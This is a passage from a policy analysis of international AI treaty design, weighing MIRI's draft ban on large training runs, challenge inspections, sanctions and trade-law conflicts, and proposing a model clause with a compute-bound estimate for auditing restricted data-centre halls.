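MIRI's draft has a more ambitious purpose than compute reporting. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. A state that receives a complaint would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could then order a challenge inspection. The host state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials from another party could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections of this kind a year, unless the Council changed the limit.

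If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also allows states to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities as a last resort to stop the development of superintelligence. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review each action.

These terms allow quick action, but a challenge inspection needs a consensus in the Council, so the United States or China could block any inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to stop it. The draft does leave both countries free to gather their own intelligence, which may be a realistic concession to two governments that would never accept being outvoted, but it gives little help to a smaller state that suspects one of them.

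The penalties are also too severe for small breaches. Nobody would bomb a data centre over a delayed power permit, and a government knows that. The draft needs milder penalties that other states would be willing to use.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests rewards for joining and penalties for staying out. Members would share access to computing clusters for beneficial uses, while non-members would lose access to advanced chips and face import bans on their AI services. Shared computing power might attract countries with few chips, but it would have little appeal for the two countries that lead the coalition.

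### Why governments might not impose the penalties

Powerful members could apply trade penalties selectively. In 2016, the FATF rated the United States non-compliant with its standard on revealing who owns companies, but did not put it on the grey list. Members suspended Russia from the FATF in 2023 after it invaded Ukraine, but in the following two years they did not agree to blacklist it, although Ukraine asked them to. Published criteria and a vote that excludes the accused state would reduce this problem, but they wouldn't make a small country willing to vote against the largest buyer of its exports.

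Penalties can also conflict with trade law. WTO rules on services generally require members to treat each other's suppliers equally, so a ban on AI from uncertified countries would need an exception, such as one for security. No WTO member has formally challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, but most countries joined that treaty quickly. A certification scheme that the United States or China refused to join would be much more likely to be challenged.

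The ten new American agreements add another obstacle because they all bar the partner from discriminating against American digital services. If Indonesia excluded American models because the United States lacked a certificate, Washington could call that discrimination, even if the rule applied to every country. CCIA's comparison shows that each agreement lets a party act under its own law when it believes the other has broken the deal. Bangladesh's expressly allows the United States to restore earlier tariffs if consultations fail. An AI treaty would need to override such clauses, and the United States would have to agree.

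Sanctions are weakest against the countries that matter most, the United States and China, because both have large home markets and can retaliate by withholding goods that others need. Collective penalties would hurt them somewhat, especially if Europe, Japan and South Korea acted together. But in the earlier model, those governments also weigh the benefit of punishing against the harm to themselves, and they may decide that one stolen AI model isn't worth a trade war. Smaller automatic penalties, such as suspending the offender's own inspection rights, would be easier to carry out because nobody would need to organise a coalition first. However, suspending inspections would also leave everyone with less information.

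### A model clause

The following clause combines the terms that seem most useful against informal pressure.

1. No party may demand a developer's source code, weights or training records for anyone other than the auditors, or make any benefit depend on their transfer, in law or in fact. No party may use a benefit or threat to delay, narrow or influence a declaration or audit.
2. A party is responsible for oral and unwritten demands by officials at any level of government, and by anyone acting at an official's request.
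3. Operators must preserve relevant records from the day auditors ask for access. If the host state has not granted access within 60 days, it has refused.
4. The inspectorate accepts confidential complaints and brings cases in its own name. It reviews every permit application for a covered data centre that officials have refused or left undecided for 60 days. Developers must report any transfer of code or weights to a local firm while such an application is pending.
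5. The inspectorate draws auditors by lot from a list agreed in advance. They may remove their findings and supporting records, but no code or weights.
6. A party may restrict access for security reasons if it states the scope and end date in writing and offers another way to answer the auditors' question. An independent reviewer may examine the reasons in confidence.
7. If a party withholds records that a review panel requests, the panel may assume that those records support the complaint. After finding a breach, it may order a new decision on the permit and bar products that use the transferred technology from other parties' markets.

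Paragraph 1 fills the gap that would have caused the home state to lose before a tribunal. How much the other paragraphs help depends on what the company and the official do next.

| What happens in the power-permit case | Effect of the clause | What the host state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The company refuses to hand over its code, and the ministry rejects the permit | The inspectorate reviews the file and can ask for grid records | Show a real shortage and deny that the official made any demand |
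| The company signs a licence, and the permit arrives a week later | The company must report the licence, and the host state must explain the timing | Keep the code, since the partner has already studied it |
| The official says nothing, and only the partner asks for the code | The host state is responsible if the official asked the partner to do it | Leave no evidence of the request |
| The official offers the permit if auditors stay out of one building | This breaches the ban on influencing an audit | Claim that the building is a secret military site |

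The clause would help most in the second case, because establishing the dates of the licence and the permit would no longer depend on anyone's memory. A company that failed to report the licence would itself risk a penalty. The clause would help least when the company refuses and the grid really is full. The demand would be a breach, but the panel would have only the manager's word for it. If the panel accepted one uncorroborated account as proof, companies that were denied a permit for legitimate reasons could invent a demand.

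### Telling a security restriction from a pretext

A host state may have good reason to keep foreigners out of part of a data centre. The WTO panel that examined the security exception in 2019 asked, among other things, whether a government's restriction could plausibly protect the interest it named. An AI treaty could make that test more practical by requiring the state to offer other evidence when it refuses access.

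Suppose the army uses a hall with 2,000 of the 10,000 chips at a site, and the auditors need to know whether the operator could have hidden a large training run there. Over 90 days, at a full speed of 10^15 operations per second each, the chips in the hall could perform

C = 2,000 × (90 × 86,400) × 10^15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is above a threshold of 10^25, so auditors who are shut out of the hall can't rule out a reportable run there. But if a trusted meter outside the hall shows that the chips were on for less than half of that time, the maximum falls below 8 × 10^24. The auditors can then rule out such a run without seeing what the army was doing, although they would have to add the hall's unexplained compute to that of other sites. A state that is really protecting military work should be willing to allow the meter.

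The state's claim that a hall is sensitive is more credible if it listed the hall before the audit and keeps domestic visitors out too. The claim is less credible if the restriction appears on the morning of the visit, covers the whole site, or disappears when the developer agrees to an unrelated demand. None of these signs is conclusive, because governments sometimes discover a real danger late, and a government that wants to obstruct audits can list many of its data centres as sensitive in advance.

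The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic would be a difficult case for the model clause. Officials had a plausible fear of hacking, but the order covered every foreigner and ended the day Lutnick announced Anthropic's promises. Under the clause, the United States could have kept the restriction while a reviewer examined the evidence, but it would have had to offer foreign auditors another way to finish their work, perhaps on Anthropic's own computers under supervision.

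A determined state could still resist at this stage by rejecting every proposed reviewer or arguing that even its reasons for secrecy are too secret for a reviewer to see. It could also answer each deadline with a request for more documents, so that no decision was ever technically late. A panel could treat such tactics as refusal, and the other parties could then apply the trade penalties if they were willing to bear the cost.

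The state could also leave the treaty. MIRI's draft tries to make leaving harder by requiring a departing state to help put its large chip clusters out of use within 12 months. A small country that depends on imported chips might comply. The United States or China would probably be less willing, since it would have to give up its most valuable computers under a treaty it had just decided to leave.
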